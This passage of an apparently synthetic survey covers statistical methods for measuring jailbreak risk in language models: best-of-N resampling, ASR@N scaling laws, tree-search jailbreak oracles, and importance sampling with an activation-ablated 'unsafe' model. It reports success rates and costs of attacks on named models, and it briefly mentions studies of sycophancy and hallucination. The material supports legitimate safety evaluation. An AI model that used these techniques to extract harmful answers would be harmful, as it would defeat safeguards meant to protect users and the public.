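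The best possible version has η = 0, so p cannot exceed e^(−α). For a typical request, Biroli's fitted values imply a ceiling of about 7% for Gemma-2-9B and 63% for Llama-3.1-8B, although the average harm probability is similar, at about 5% and 6%. All versions therefore work about equally well on Gemma, and success depends mostly on which answer the model samples. On Llama, a few versions are very effective and most are not. These percentages depend on a lenient judge, and human readers agreed with only 14% of its harmful labels for one of the other models. They still suggest that the relative importance of the version and the sampled answer can vary greatly between models.

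### When 100 attempts are really one

Repeating an attack helps only if something differs between attempts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that an early version of their experiment didn't meet this condition. They disguised each harmful request in a fixed way and sent it 100 times at temperature 0 with the same random seed. The 100 answers differed only because of small computational variations from batching, so they were in effect a single attempt.

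They set the temperature to 1 and ran everything again. They also recommend counting the distinct answers to each request and dividing by the number of attempts. In the main corrected experiments, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1. A low ratio doesn't always mean an error, since a filter that blocks every attempt may return the same refusal each time. A model can also refuse in 100 different ways, so a high ratio doesn't prove that the attempts gave the attacker 100 real chances.

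The corrected experiment shows that resampling a fixed prompt can be very effective if the prompt works occasionally. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B with a defence that tells the model to assess each request before answering. The disguised requests succeeded in 4.7% of single attempts, but 67% of them succeeded at least once in 100 attempts. For 24% of requests, at least one answer contained specific, usable details. Best-of-N with random changes to the text succeeded on only 3% of requests.

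The 67% is well below the 99% expected if every request carried the same risk, so some requests were much harder to attack than others. This variation also affects comparisons between defences. On Gemma-2-9B, the self-assessment defence stopped 99.8% of attempts and a separate classifier stopped 95.6%. Yet within 100 attempts, the attack got past self-assessment on 12 of 100 requests and past the classifier on 10. Self-assessment failed on fewer attempts, but its failures were spread over more requests.

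### Newer commercial models

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are old models, so their results are weak evidence about current products, which often have additional filters. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence on newer models in *AI Security Leaderboard*, although they did not measure best-of-N success. In July 2026, their organisation, FAR.AI, tested four companies' flagship models on requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

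A program combined known jailbreak techniques at random to create 1,000 attacks. Experts chose the combinations for another 500. The researchers called an attack universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one area of risk.

| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Universal attacks among 500 chosen by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
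| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Random trial and error was therefore still enough to defeat some flagship models in mid-2026. Finding one universal attack this way cost an estimated $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Finding no universal attacks among 1,000 random combinations means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such combinations are universal for that model. This is good evidence of better safeguards, but the 75% threshold misses weaker attacks. An attack that worked on 5% of attempts would not count, although an attacker who could repeat it 100 times would nearly always succeed. The test also excluded methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's answers.

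### Combining sampling with prompt search

Many automated attacks improve a prompt over hundreds of search steps. Researchers have usually tested the final prompt by generating a single greedy answer. Beyer and colleagues argue that this is an inefficient use of the attacker's computation, because one search step takes 35 to 392 times as much computation as sampling one answer. In GCG, a well-known method that uses the model's gradients to adjust the prompt, generating the final answer takes less than 0.01% of the computation.

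They ran five search methods against four open models with at most 8 billion parameters and saved the prompts from each step. They then sampled many answers to these prompts and compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of computation between search and sampling. Adding samples raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points with the same computation, or matched the original success rate with up to 100 times less. It made little difference whether the samples were drawn at the end of the search or throughout it.

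To see why the combination works, the harm probability can be split into two factors:

p = P(the model does not refuse) × P(the answer is harmful, given that the model does not refuse)

Search mainly made refusals rarer. In GCG attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, the answers that were not refusals hardly became more harmful, and many stayed incomplete or irrelevant. Beyer and colleagues expected this of methods that only reward the model for starting to comply, but they saw almost the same pattern with a method that rewards harmful answers directly, and they could not explain why.

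A greedy test can miss this kind of progress. Suppose search reduces refusals from 98% to 80%, and half of the other answers are harmful. The probability of a harmful answer then rises from 1% to 10%. The greedy answer may well still be a refusal, but the chance of at least one harmful answer in 50 samples rises from 39% to 99.5%.

Among the search methods, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, a method called PAIR consistently produced later prompts that worked better than the first. With the other methods, a longer search may succeed more often mainly because it samples more answers.

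As in Angell and colleagues' tests, the number of samples affected which model looked safer. In one comparison, the GCG attack succeeded on 20% of requests to Gemma 3 1B and 37% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B when the researchers sampled one answer per request. With 50 answers per request, it succeeded on 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama.

Because refusals depend heavily on their opening, Beyer and colleagues also tried searching for prompts that make the first token of the answer less predictable, without aiming for any particular answer. On Llama 3.1 8B, these prompts produced harmful answers to 29% of requests with one sample and 84% with 50. The unchanged requests produced them for 46% with 50 samples and 65% with 1,000. On a model that Qi and colleagues had trained to return to a refusal after a harmful opening, the search succeeded on 1% of requests with one sample and 55% with 50. So a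 prompt that almost always fails when tested with one sample can still be likely to produce a harmful answer within a few dozen.

### The jailbreak oracle problem

An evaluator who samples a model and sees only refusals can't be sure that it will never give a harmful answer. In *LLM Jailbreak Oracle*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed checking whether any harmful answer has a probability above a chosen threshold, given a model, a prompt, the decoding settings and a judge. In computer science, an oracle is an imagined device that always answers such a yes-or-no question correctly. The researchers' program, BOA, tries to approximate one by searching through the possible answers.

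Long answers are less probable than short ones, so the threshold depends on length:

threshold for n tokens = ε × L_n

L_n is the average probability of the first n tokens of an ordinary answer, and ε is a number that the evaluator chooses. A later version of the paper, *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, usually sets ε to 0.0001 and describes this as covering harmful answers that may appear once in 10,000 generations. This description is misleading because the threshold is ε times L_n, and L_n is usually very small. If L_n is one in a million, the threshold is one in ten billion.

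### Searching the tree instead of sampling

The possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds a token and each complete path is one answer. If the sampler allows ten tokens at every step, there are 10^20 possible answers of 20 tokens, so no program can check them all.

Random sampling starts each answer from the beginning and picks each token according to its probability. If the model refuses 99.9% of the time, nearly all of the samples are refusals, and many may repeat earlier ones. A tree search keeps a list of unfinished answers and can return to any of them. BOA first samples a few complete answers, in case a harmful one is easy to find. A judge then scores unfinished answers, and BOA extends the ones most likely to become harmful and drops those that fall below the probability threshold. This lets it explore openings that random sampling would rarely produce.

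Lin and colleagues tested 128 harmful requests, searching for up to ten minutes on each. They let random sampling process the same number of tokens as the search. The table shows the percentage of requests for which each method found a harmful answer.

| Model | Random sampling | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 24.2% |
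| Qwen 3 8B | 14.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 14.1% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.9% | 7.0% |

Tree search did better on every model, but the difference was more than 4 percentage points only on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B. Beam search, which keeps only the most probable unfinished answers at each step, did about as well as random sampling overall, probably because the most probable paths usually lead to refusals.

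The decoding settings had a much larger effect. With top-k truncation, tree search found harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B for over 90% of requests, compared with 24.2% under the default settings, which use top-p. Top-p can remove every alternative when a refusal is nearly certain, while top-k always keeps a fixed number of tokens, however improbable they are. Lin and colleagues think this supports Huang and colleagues' hypothesis that safety training overfits to the default settings. But a less strict sampler would allow more harmful paths even without overfitting. The 90% is also the share of requests for which a harmful path exists, which may be very different from how often the model would sample one.

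### What a search can guarantee

If the search finds a harmful answer, that proves the model can produce one, provided that the judge labelled it correctly. If the search covers every path above the probability threshold and finds no harmful answer, then no single answer above that threshold is harmful, according to the judge. If time runs out first, the result is inconclusive.

Many searches ran out of time. For Llama 3.1 8B, BOA found harmful answers to 31 of the 128 requests, timed out on 89, and completed the search without finding one on only 8. For Llama 3.1 70B, the numbers were 17, 53 and 58. Even a completed search is slightly approximate, because BOA considers only the 512 most probable tokens at each step. *LLM Jailbreak Oracle* therefore treats a "no" as provisional.

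The threshold applies to individual answers, so even a perfect "no" would not put a useful limit on the harm probability. Suppose a model can express the same harmful instructions in a million ways, each with a probability of one in a billion. If the threshold is one in 100 million, the oracle would correctly answer "no" because no single wording exceeds it. Yet the probabilities of all the wordings add up to a harm probability of one in 1,000. A "yes" can overstate the risk, since the harmful answer that the search found may be so improbable that no user would ever see it.

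*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses a tree search to put limits on the total probability of harmful answers instead. The search always extends the most probable unfinished answer, and a fixed, repeatable test classifies each complete one. Suppose the complete harmful answers have a combined probability of 3%, the complete harmless ones 85% and the unfinished ones 12%. The probability of harm is then at least 3%, if all the unfinished answers turn out harmless, and at most 15%, if they all turn out harmful. The limits can only get closer together as the search continues, and they are valid whenever it stops.

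The researchers tested five open models for toxic text, leaked email addresses and insecure code. In the toxicity test, BEAVER proved a toxicity rate above 10% for 7.6 times as many prompts as a sampling method did. The sampling method also had to provide absolute proof, so it added up the exact probabilities of the distinct answers it had sampled and ignored how often toxic answers appeared. Ordinary statistical sampling would be a stronger baseline. The budget allowed about 78 full-length answers per prompt. If 30% of answers were toxic, about 23 of the 78 would be, which is enough to be confident that the true rate is above 10%, though not to prove it.

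BEAVER needs the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial products. It also works only for short answers, because longer ones have too many possible paths. Even in tests with answers of at most 32 tokens, the upper and lower limits were sometimes far apart, such as 9% and 32% for Qwen3-4B's average toxicity rate. The range should be narrower for a model that nearly always gives the same short refusal. For longer and more varied answers, sampling can currently establish a much lower upper limit. For example, if 10,000 sampled answers are all harmless, the rate of harmful answers is below about 3 in 10,000 (with 95% confidence).

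## Predicting success after many attempts from a few

Making 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, as in the best-of-N experiments, can take generating nearly 1.6 million answers. Evaluators would rather make about 100 attempts per request and predict what would happen after thousands.

As long as N is no larger than the number of answers already collected, they can calculate ASR@N directly. If s of the b answers to a request were harmful, the chance that N answers picked at random from them include at least one harmful answer is

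1 − C(b − s, N) / C(b, N)

where C(b, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from b. With 3 harmful answers among 100, a selection of 10 includes at least one of them 27% of the time. For N above 100 there are not enough answers to choose from, so the evaluator has to assume something about how the curve continues.

### Why the average falls more slowly than any single request

A request is unbroken if no attempt at it has succeeded so far. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that a request is still unbroken after N attempts is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially as N grows. With p = 0.01, it is 37% after 100 attempts, 13% after 200 and 0.004% after 1,000.

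When Hughes and colleagues averaged over many requests, they found a much slower decline. Their results roughly fitted a power law:

−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b)

When ASR@N is close to 100%, the left side is almost equal to the share of requests still unbroken. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in N divides the left side by the same number, whether N goes from 10 to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000.

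*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how exponential declines can average out to a power law. Requests differ in p, and the easy ones succeed in the first few attempts. The average then depends increasingly on a small group of requests whose p is close to zero.

Suppose half of a benchmark's requests have p = 0.1, a quarter have p = 0.01, an eighth have p = 0.001, and so on. The share of requests still unbroken is 65% after 10 attempts, 33% after 100, 16% after 1,000 and 8% after 10,000. This share roughly halves with every tenfold increase in attempts, even though the unbroken share within each group falls exponentially.

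In general, most requests still unbroken after N attempts have a p below about 1/N. If the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the share with p below 1/N is proportional to N^(−b), which is a power law with exponent b. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that such a density produces a power law at large N and, under mild conditions, that a power law requires such a density.

This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with the best-of-N attack improving faster than a power law. The attack succeeded on every request within the allowed number of attempts, so no group of very hard requests slowed the average down.

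Power laws may partly reflect how people build benchmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that designers deliberately include a range of difficulties, and that researchers pay more attention to results that follow a neat law. If so, the exponent reflects the set of requests as much as the model.

### The trouble with drawing a straight line

A power law becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so the simplest forecast extends the line. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to their first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate after 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and speech. The average error was 4.6 percentage points, but the predictions were consistently too low for models with high final success rates.

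Judging errors also distorted some of the curves. The attack stopped when the judge flagged an answer as harmful, but people later reclassified some of those answers as harmless. Those requests then counted as unbroken no matter how large N was, so the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 levelled off too early.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) identifies statistical problems with this method. Ordinary regression treats the points as independent and equally precise, but they all come from the same answers, and their precision varies with N. The fitted line can also predict success rates above 100%.

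A more basic problem is that a power law may appear only at large N. For example, if the unbroken share is 0.9/N + 0.1/N^0.1, the first term shrinks much faster than the second, which dominates at large N. The share falls from 100% at N = 1 to 17% at N = 10. A straight line through those points on a log-log plot predicts 0.5% at N = 1,000, but the true value is 5.1%, about ten times as high.

Kazdan and colleagues instead estimated how p varies across problems. They also sampled adaptively, giving each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far. Learning whether an easy problem has a p of 0.25 or 0.75 barely helps predict success after 1,000 attempts, because the problem will be solved by then either way.

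They tested the method on mathematics, programming and jailbreak data with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem. Across the models and datasets, its predictions were closer to the true values than those of the straight line or an earlier distribution-based method. Adaptive sampling clearly helped in some simulations, but they could not show how much it contributed on the real data.

### SABER: one distribution for all requests

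SABER, the method of Feng and colleagues, makes a similar assumption about how p varies. It treats the values of p across requests as draws from a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

The smaller α is, the more requests have a p close to zero. This α has nothing to do with the one in Biroli's formula for p. Averaging (1 − p)^N over the distribution gives, for large N,

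1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α)

where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β), and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. In the simplest case, α and β are both 1 and every value of p is equally likely. The exact unbroken share is then 1/(N + 1), which is close to 1/N.

The method has three steps:

1. Make n attempts at each request and count the harmful answers.
2. Find the α and β under which those counts are most likely.
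3. Start from the measured ASR@n and use α to extend the curve.

The formula for the last step is called the anchored estimator:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

If ASR@100 is 40% and α is 0.3, the predicted ASR@10,000 is 1 − 0.6 × (100/10,000)^0.3, or about 85%. The last factor is about 0.25, so the unbroken share falls from 60% to 15%. An α of 0.2 would give a prediction of 76%, and an α of 0.4 would give 90%.

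Other assumptions give very different predictions from the same starting point. If every request had the same p, practically all would be broken after 10,000 attempts. If each request's p equaled its observed rate, success would stay at 40%, because a request with no harmful answers in 100 attempts would have p = 0.

Feng and colleagues used this second assumption as their baseline. The assumption fails because 100 attempts at a breakable request often all fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.005, all 100 fail 61% of the time, yet more than 99% of the time at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed.

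They tested three attacks on two models with 159 HarmBench requests. One attack makes random changes to the text, ADV-LLM uses a trained model to add text to the request, and Jailbreak-R1 uses a reasoning model to rewrite it. The table shows ASR@1000 as labelled by one of the two judges. Both predictions are based on 100 attempts per request.

| Attack and model | Measured | Baseline | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|
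| Random changes, GPT-4.1-mini | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Jailbreak-R1, GPT-4.1-mini | 100.0% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| Random changes, Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| ADV-LLM, Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

SABER's average error across both judges was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the individual results average 1.66.) The error rose to only 2.9 points when the researchers fitted the distribution to 40 requests instead of 159.

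These are good forecasts, but the test was fairly easy. The baseline can hardly predict any new successes, several of the attacks had already broken nearly every request, and the forecasts extended only from 100 attempts to 1,000. Nine of the twelve predictions were too low, which could mean that the true curve falls faster than the fitted power law.

### When the weaker attack overtakes

The value of α can matter more than the success rate on the first attempt. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM had a higher ASR@1 than random text changes, but the random changes overtook it by N = 15. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75%. SABER's predictions imply an α of about 0.33 for the random changes and 0.15 for ADV-LLM.

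A larger α therefore means that success grows faster with more attempts. Feng and colleagues say at one point that risk grows rapidly when α is small, but their own formula implies the opposite. Solving it for N gives the number of attempts needed to reach a target success rate τ:

N ≈ n × [(1 − ASR@n) / (1 − τ)]^(1/α)

If ASR@100 is 40%, reaching 95% takes about 400,000 attempts when α is 0.3, but only about 6,300 when α is 0.6.

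This estimate is very sensitive to α, though it worked reasonably well in three tests that needed only a short extrapolation. Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to predict that reaching 95% would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

### An exponent that keeps rising

Biroli argues that ASR@N doesn't follow a fixed power law. Each request has an average harm probability p, taken over all random versions of its prompt. In the barrier model, p is roughly log-normal across requests, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve.

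The log-normal distribution differs from the Beta distribution in the hardest requests. In the made-up benchmark above, each tenfold reduction in p halves the number of requests. In a log-normal distribution, the number drops by a factor that grows with each reduction. Biroli's fitted values for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imply that 45% of requests have a p below 1 in 100, 8% below 1 in 1,000 and 0.3% below 1 in 10,000.

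Because extremely hard requests are scarce, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts falls faster and faster on a logarithmic scale. The exponent rises with N, whereas under a power law it would be constant. Biroli measured the exponent for this model with two judges.

| | N = 30 | N = 100 | N = 300 | N = 1,000 | N = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
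| Stricter judge | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Barrier model, stricter judge | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

A forecast with a fixed exponent would then overestimate safety. In the earlier example, an exponent that averaged 0.6 between 100 and 10,000 attempts would raise the predicted success rate from 85% to 96%. A rising exponent would also explain the low predictions from Hughes and colleagues and from SABER, although neither result is a direct test of it.

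### Two budgets

SABER counts all attempts together, because it treats each one as a fresh draw from the whole process. Biroli's model counts the versions of a request, N, separately from the answers to each version, M.

When M, the number of answers per version, is small, success depends mostly on the total number of answers, N × M. Ten versions with two answers each work about as well as 20 versions with one. In Biroli's fits, repeats start to help less at roughly 15 answers per version for Gemma-2-9B, 6 for Qwen2.5-3B and 2 for Llama-3.1-8B. If trying a new version takes no more resources than sampling another answer to an old one, it is always at least as good a choice. An evaluator who samples many answers to a few versions could therefore underestimate what an attacker would achieve by spreading the same number of attempts over more versions.

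The main test used two Qwen models and 400 requests. Biroli fitted the barrier model to 100 versions of each request, with 300 answers per version, then compared its predictions with a separate run of 10,000 versions with one answer each. The barrier model's predicted unbroken share was typically off by a factor of 1.04 to 1.23, depending on the Qwen model and how answers were labelled. The Beta distribution was off by a factor of 1.25 to 1.9, and a simple power law by a factor of 1.4 to 20.

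An error by a factor of 2 can be small in percentage points. If 4% of requests remain unbroken and the forecast is 8%, the predicted success rate is 92% instead of 96%. SABER's error of 1.66 points therefore can't be compared directly with Biroli's factors.

The barrier model's successful prediction also relied on a fit to 30,000 answers per request, three times as many as in the run it predicted. The result is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but it does not show that 100 answers per request would be enough to forecast it.

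When fitted to a random half of the requests, the model beat the Beta distribution on the unseen half under all three ways of labelling answers. On a second benchmark, it was more accurate with the lenient judge, but all the methods did about equally well with stricter labels. Many of those requests stayed unbroken throughout, so the test could not distinguish the methods.

### Does the decline become exponential?

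Some attacks improve even faster. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, compared repeated sampling of ordinary harmful requests with repeated sampling after an attack had added specially optimised text. The ordinary requests followed a power law. With the added text, the unbroken share could fall much faster:

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

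The exponent ν plays the same role as α in SABER. The new factor, e^(−μN), makes little difference at first but eventually dominates. With μ = 0.001, it reduces the unbroken share by about 10% after 100 attempts and by a factor of about 22,000 after 10,000. The change from one kind of decline to the other is called a crossover.

In this theory, the crossover occurs if even the safest request has some minimum probability of harm, which is roughly μ when μ is small. Halder and colleagues suggest that a weak attack leaves some requests almost perfectly safe, while a strong one makes every request at least somewhat vulnerable. The crossover was clear in Llama-3.2-3B, but a stronger OpenAI model still followed an approximate power law under attack.

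Biroli replies that a finite set of requests can produce the same pattern. The average over 400 requests is a sum of 400 exponential curves. Once all the other requests have almost certainly broken, only the hardest one still affects the average, and its curve is exponential. This happens at around N = 1/p for that request, even if harder requests exist outside the benchmark.

To test this, Biroli drew random subsets of different sizes from the 400 requests. Each subset followed the barrier model at first, then dropped exponentially once its hardest request dominated. The drop came later in larger subsets, as expected if the size of the dataset causes it. If a minimum p shared by all requests caused the drop, adding more requests would not keep delaying it.

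The same explanation could account for the difference Halder and colleagues saw. Added text that raises p for every request also raises it for the hardest one, so the exponential drop appears within fewer attempts. But Biroli did not test this. The subset experiment used random variations of each request, and the barrier model does not cover attacks that optimise text step by step. The dataset explanation seems more likely for Biroli's own results, but the cause of the crossover under optimised attacks is still uncertain.

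The answer affects what a 100% success rate means. If p is above some positive minimum for every possible request, enough attempts will also break new requests. If the drop comes only from the size of the benchmark, an attack can break all 400 requests and still fail on harder ones outside the benchmark.

### When the forecast no longer applies

A fitted curve applies only to the combination of requests, attack, model and judge it was fitted to. Feng and colleagues warn that α and β may change if the requests change. In Biroli's second benchmark, the typical p ranged from about 2% to 7% across six categories of harm under the lenient judge, so a benchmark with a different mix of categories would have a different curve.

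The choice of judge can matter even more. On identical answers from Qwen2.5-3B, the typical p was about 30 times higher with the lenient judge than with the stricter one. After 10,000 attempts, all 400 requests counted as broken under the lenient judge, while 5 remained unbroken under the stricter judge and 39 remained unbroken when both judges had to agree.

False alarms distort the curve most at its far end, where the competing laws differ most. On the 20 hardest requests, a human check found real harm in only 2 of 97 answers that only the lenient judge had flagged. Much of the curve for those requests therefore reflects the lenient judge's mistakes. The exponent also rose with the stricter judge, which is consistent with Biroli's argument.

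SABER's standard formula also assumes that every request eventually breaks. If a filter blocks some requests completely, success levels off below 100%. In the example with 85% predicted success, the prediction drops to 77% if 10% of requests are unbreakable and the rest follow the same exponent. Feng and colleagues offer a version of the formula for this case, but 100 attempts are too few to distinguish a request with p = 0 from one with p = 0.00001, because both will almost always produce no harmful answers.

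The forecasts assume that p stays the same from the first attempt to the last, which is reasonable for an open-weight model on the attacker's own computer. But a company that hosts a model can block an account after repeated refusals or update its filters, so later attempts may never happen or may be less likely to succeed.

Attempts can also depend on each other. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that adapt each prompt to earlier answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that when attempts are nearly identical, the formula for selecting N answers from those already collected still gives a result, but that result does not describe N real attempts by an attacker.

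The forecasts apply to an attacker who keeps trying the same request. In the made-up benchmark, 100 attempts at one randomly chosen request have a 67% chance of at least one success. An attacker who would accept any harmful answer could choose a new request at random for each attempt. The average p is about 5.3%, so the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 99.6%.

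## Estimating harmful answers too rare to observe

When a model refuses a request in every sample, there is no success rate to extrapolate from, but the test still puts an upper limit on the harm probability p. If p were 1%, all of 300 samples would be harmless only 4.9% of the time. A run of 300 harmless answers is therefore good evidence that p is below about 1%. For n harmless answers in a row, the upper 95% confidence limit is

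1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The true p could be anywhere below that limit, including zero. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about 3 million harmless answers to a single request. Measuring a p of one in a million with a standard error of 10% of p takes about 100 harmful answers, and so about 100 million samples.

Such small probabilities matter because models receive so many requests. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). Even if only one in 250 of those messages had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, ChatGPT would give about ten harmful answers on an average day.

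### Sampling from a less safe model

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They sample answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model, which gives harmful answers much more often. They then weight each answer by how probable it is under the real model compared with the unsafe one:

estimate of p = (1/k) × sum over the k answers of [P_real(answer) / P_unsafe(answer)] × h(answer)

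Here h is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Each model can compute the probability of a finished answer in a single pass.

Suppose a model can give only three answers to a request.

| Answer | Real model | Unsafe model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Harmful answer A | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.008% | 40% | 0.0002 |

The true p is 0.01%. Of 100 answers from the unsafe model, about 50 will be harmful. Each of these adds 0.0002 to the sum, and the refusals add nothing. The total is about 0.01, and dividing by 100 gives an estimate of 0.0001, or 0.01%, with a standard error of about 10% of that estimate. Plain sampling would need about a million answers to be that precise.

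Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by finding a direction that separates the model's activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones. Partly removing that direction while the model writes makes it less likely to refuse. This takes no training, and they can adjust how much of the direction to remove.

### Why a bad sampling model gives unstable estimates

The example works well because the unsafe model gives A and B in the same ratio as the real model. Suppose it gave A 49.9% of the time and B 0.1%. Harmful answers would be just as common, but the weight of A would drop to 0.00004 and the weight of B would rise to 0.08. About 90% of the time, 100 samples would contain no B, and the estimate would be about 0.002%, a fifth of the true value. In most of the other cases, a single B would raise the estimate to about 0.08%, eight times the true value. The estimates would be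 right on average, but almost all of them would be far from the true value.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error. In slightly rearranged form, it is

(standard error / p)² = (1 − r + D) / (k × r)

where r is the share of the unsafe model's answers that are harmful. D is the chi-square divergence, which measures how much its mix of harmful answers differs from the real model's mix. In the first example, r is 0.5 and D is 0, so 100 samples give a standard error of 10%. In the second, r is still 0.5, but D is about 319 and the standard error is about 250%. Making a model more willing to cause harm can therefore make the estimate worse, if the model comes to favour a few kinds of harmful answer.

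The samples may not reveal the problem, because in the 90% of cases without a B, all the harmful answers have the same weight and the estimate looks stable. Yang and colleagues warn that the usual check, which measures how evenly the weight is spread over the samples, can miss this kind of failure.

This problem is worse for long answers because an answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the real model gives each token 1.05 times the probability that the unsafe model does, a 200-token answer has a weight of 1.05^200, or about 17,000.

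### Mixing models and switching back

Angell and colleagues use two techniques to keep the weights under control. One is to mix the two models at every token:

P_mix(token) = (1 − m) × P_unsafe(token) + m × P_real(token)

The mixture always gives a token at least m times its real probability, so no single token can multiply the weight by more than 1/m. With m = 0.5, that limit is 2, but over 200 tokens the weight could still reach 2^200.

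The other technique uses the unsafe model to generate only the first few tokens, then switches to the real model. From that point on, the two probabilities are equal and cancel out. If the switch comes after ten tokens and m is 0.5, the weight can't exceed 2^10, or 1,024. Switching early suits refusals because they depend heavily on their opening tokens.

Both techniques also make harmful answers rarer in the sample, so their settings involve a trade-off. To choose them, Angell and colleagues sampled answers to 10% of the requests under many random settings. They then picked the settings that gave the highest probability, after weighting, to the harmful answers they found. They used the same settings for every request, although some requests might have needed different ones.

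### How well the estimates agree with brute force

Angell and colleagues compared estimates from 1,000 weighted samples with the results for the five models they had sampled 10,000 times per request. Most of the estimates agreed closely. The researchers report matching brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimating probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

The comparison left out requests for which brute force had found no harmful answers, which is where the method would be most useful. The brute-force figures are also imprecise for rare harms. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 are consistent with a true probability of about 0.05% to 0.18%, and one in 10,000 with about 0.0003% to 0.06%. The evidence for the method is therefore good for probabilities down to about 1 in 1,000 and weaker at 1 in 10,000. Some of the paper's estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion,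 too low to check by sampling.

The same approach worked for two problems that can occur with harmless requests: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts). For example, when asked about the Pacific tree octopus, an internet hoax, Llama-3.1-8B answered once that it had found no reliable information and another time described the octopus as a real species. With 20 questions per problem and two models, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. The advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer. The questions were leading, so the rates don't apply to ordinary conversations.

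### The same request in other words

A faster method let Angell and colleagues estimate p for many versions of each request. They had xAI's Grok-3 reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. The wording often changed p by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated p was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the rewording that gave the highest estimate.

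Picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates will exaggerate the effect, because the highest estimate is high partly by chance. Angell and colleagues therefore checked 100 requests by plain sampling, with 100 answers to each version. The table shows the percentage of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | Original wording | Wording with the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
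| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The effect is clearly real, although some of it may come from changes in meaning. In one example, the user openly wanted to trick a shop into giving a refund, while the reworded request asked for help proceeding legally. Most published rewordings stay closer to the original than this one.

A very low p for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will refuse the same request when other users word it differently. An evaluator needs to know how p varies across the requests people actually send.

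### Forecasting the worst request in a deployment

Jones and colleagues try to forecast the highest p among a large number of future requests from a much smaller test set. They convert the p of each test request into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest scores should follow a simple pattern under fairly general conditions:

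log(share of requests with a score above s) ≈ a × s + b

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests then divides −log p for the worst request by a constant. Suppose the worst request typically has p = 10^−6 among 100 requests and 10^−4 among 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10^−2.67 (about 0.2%) for 10,000 requests and 10^−1.78 (about 1.7%) for 100,000.

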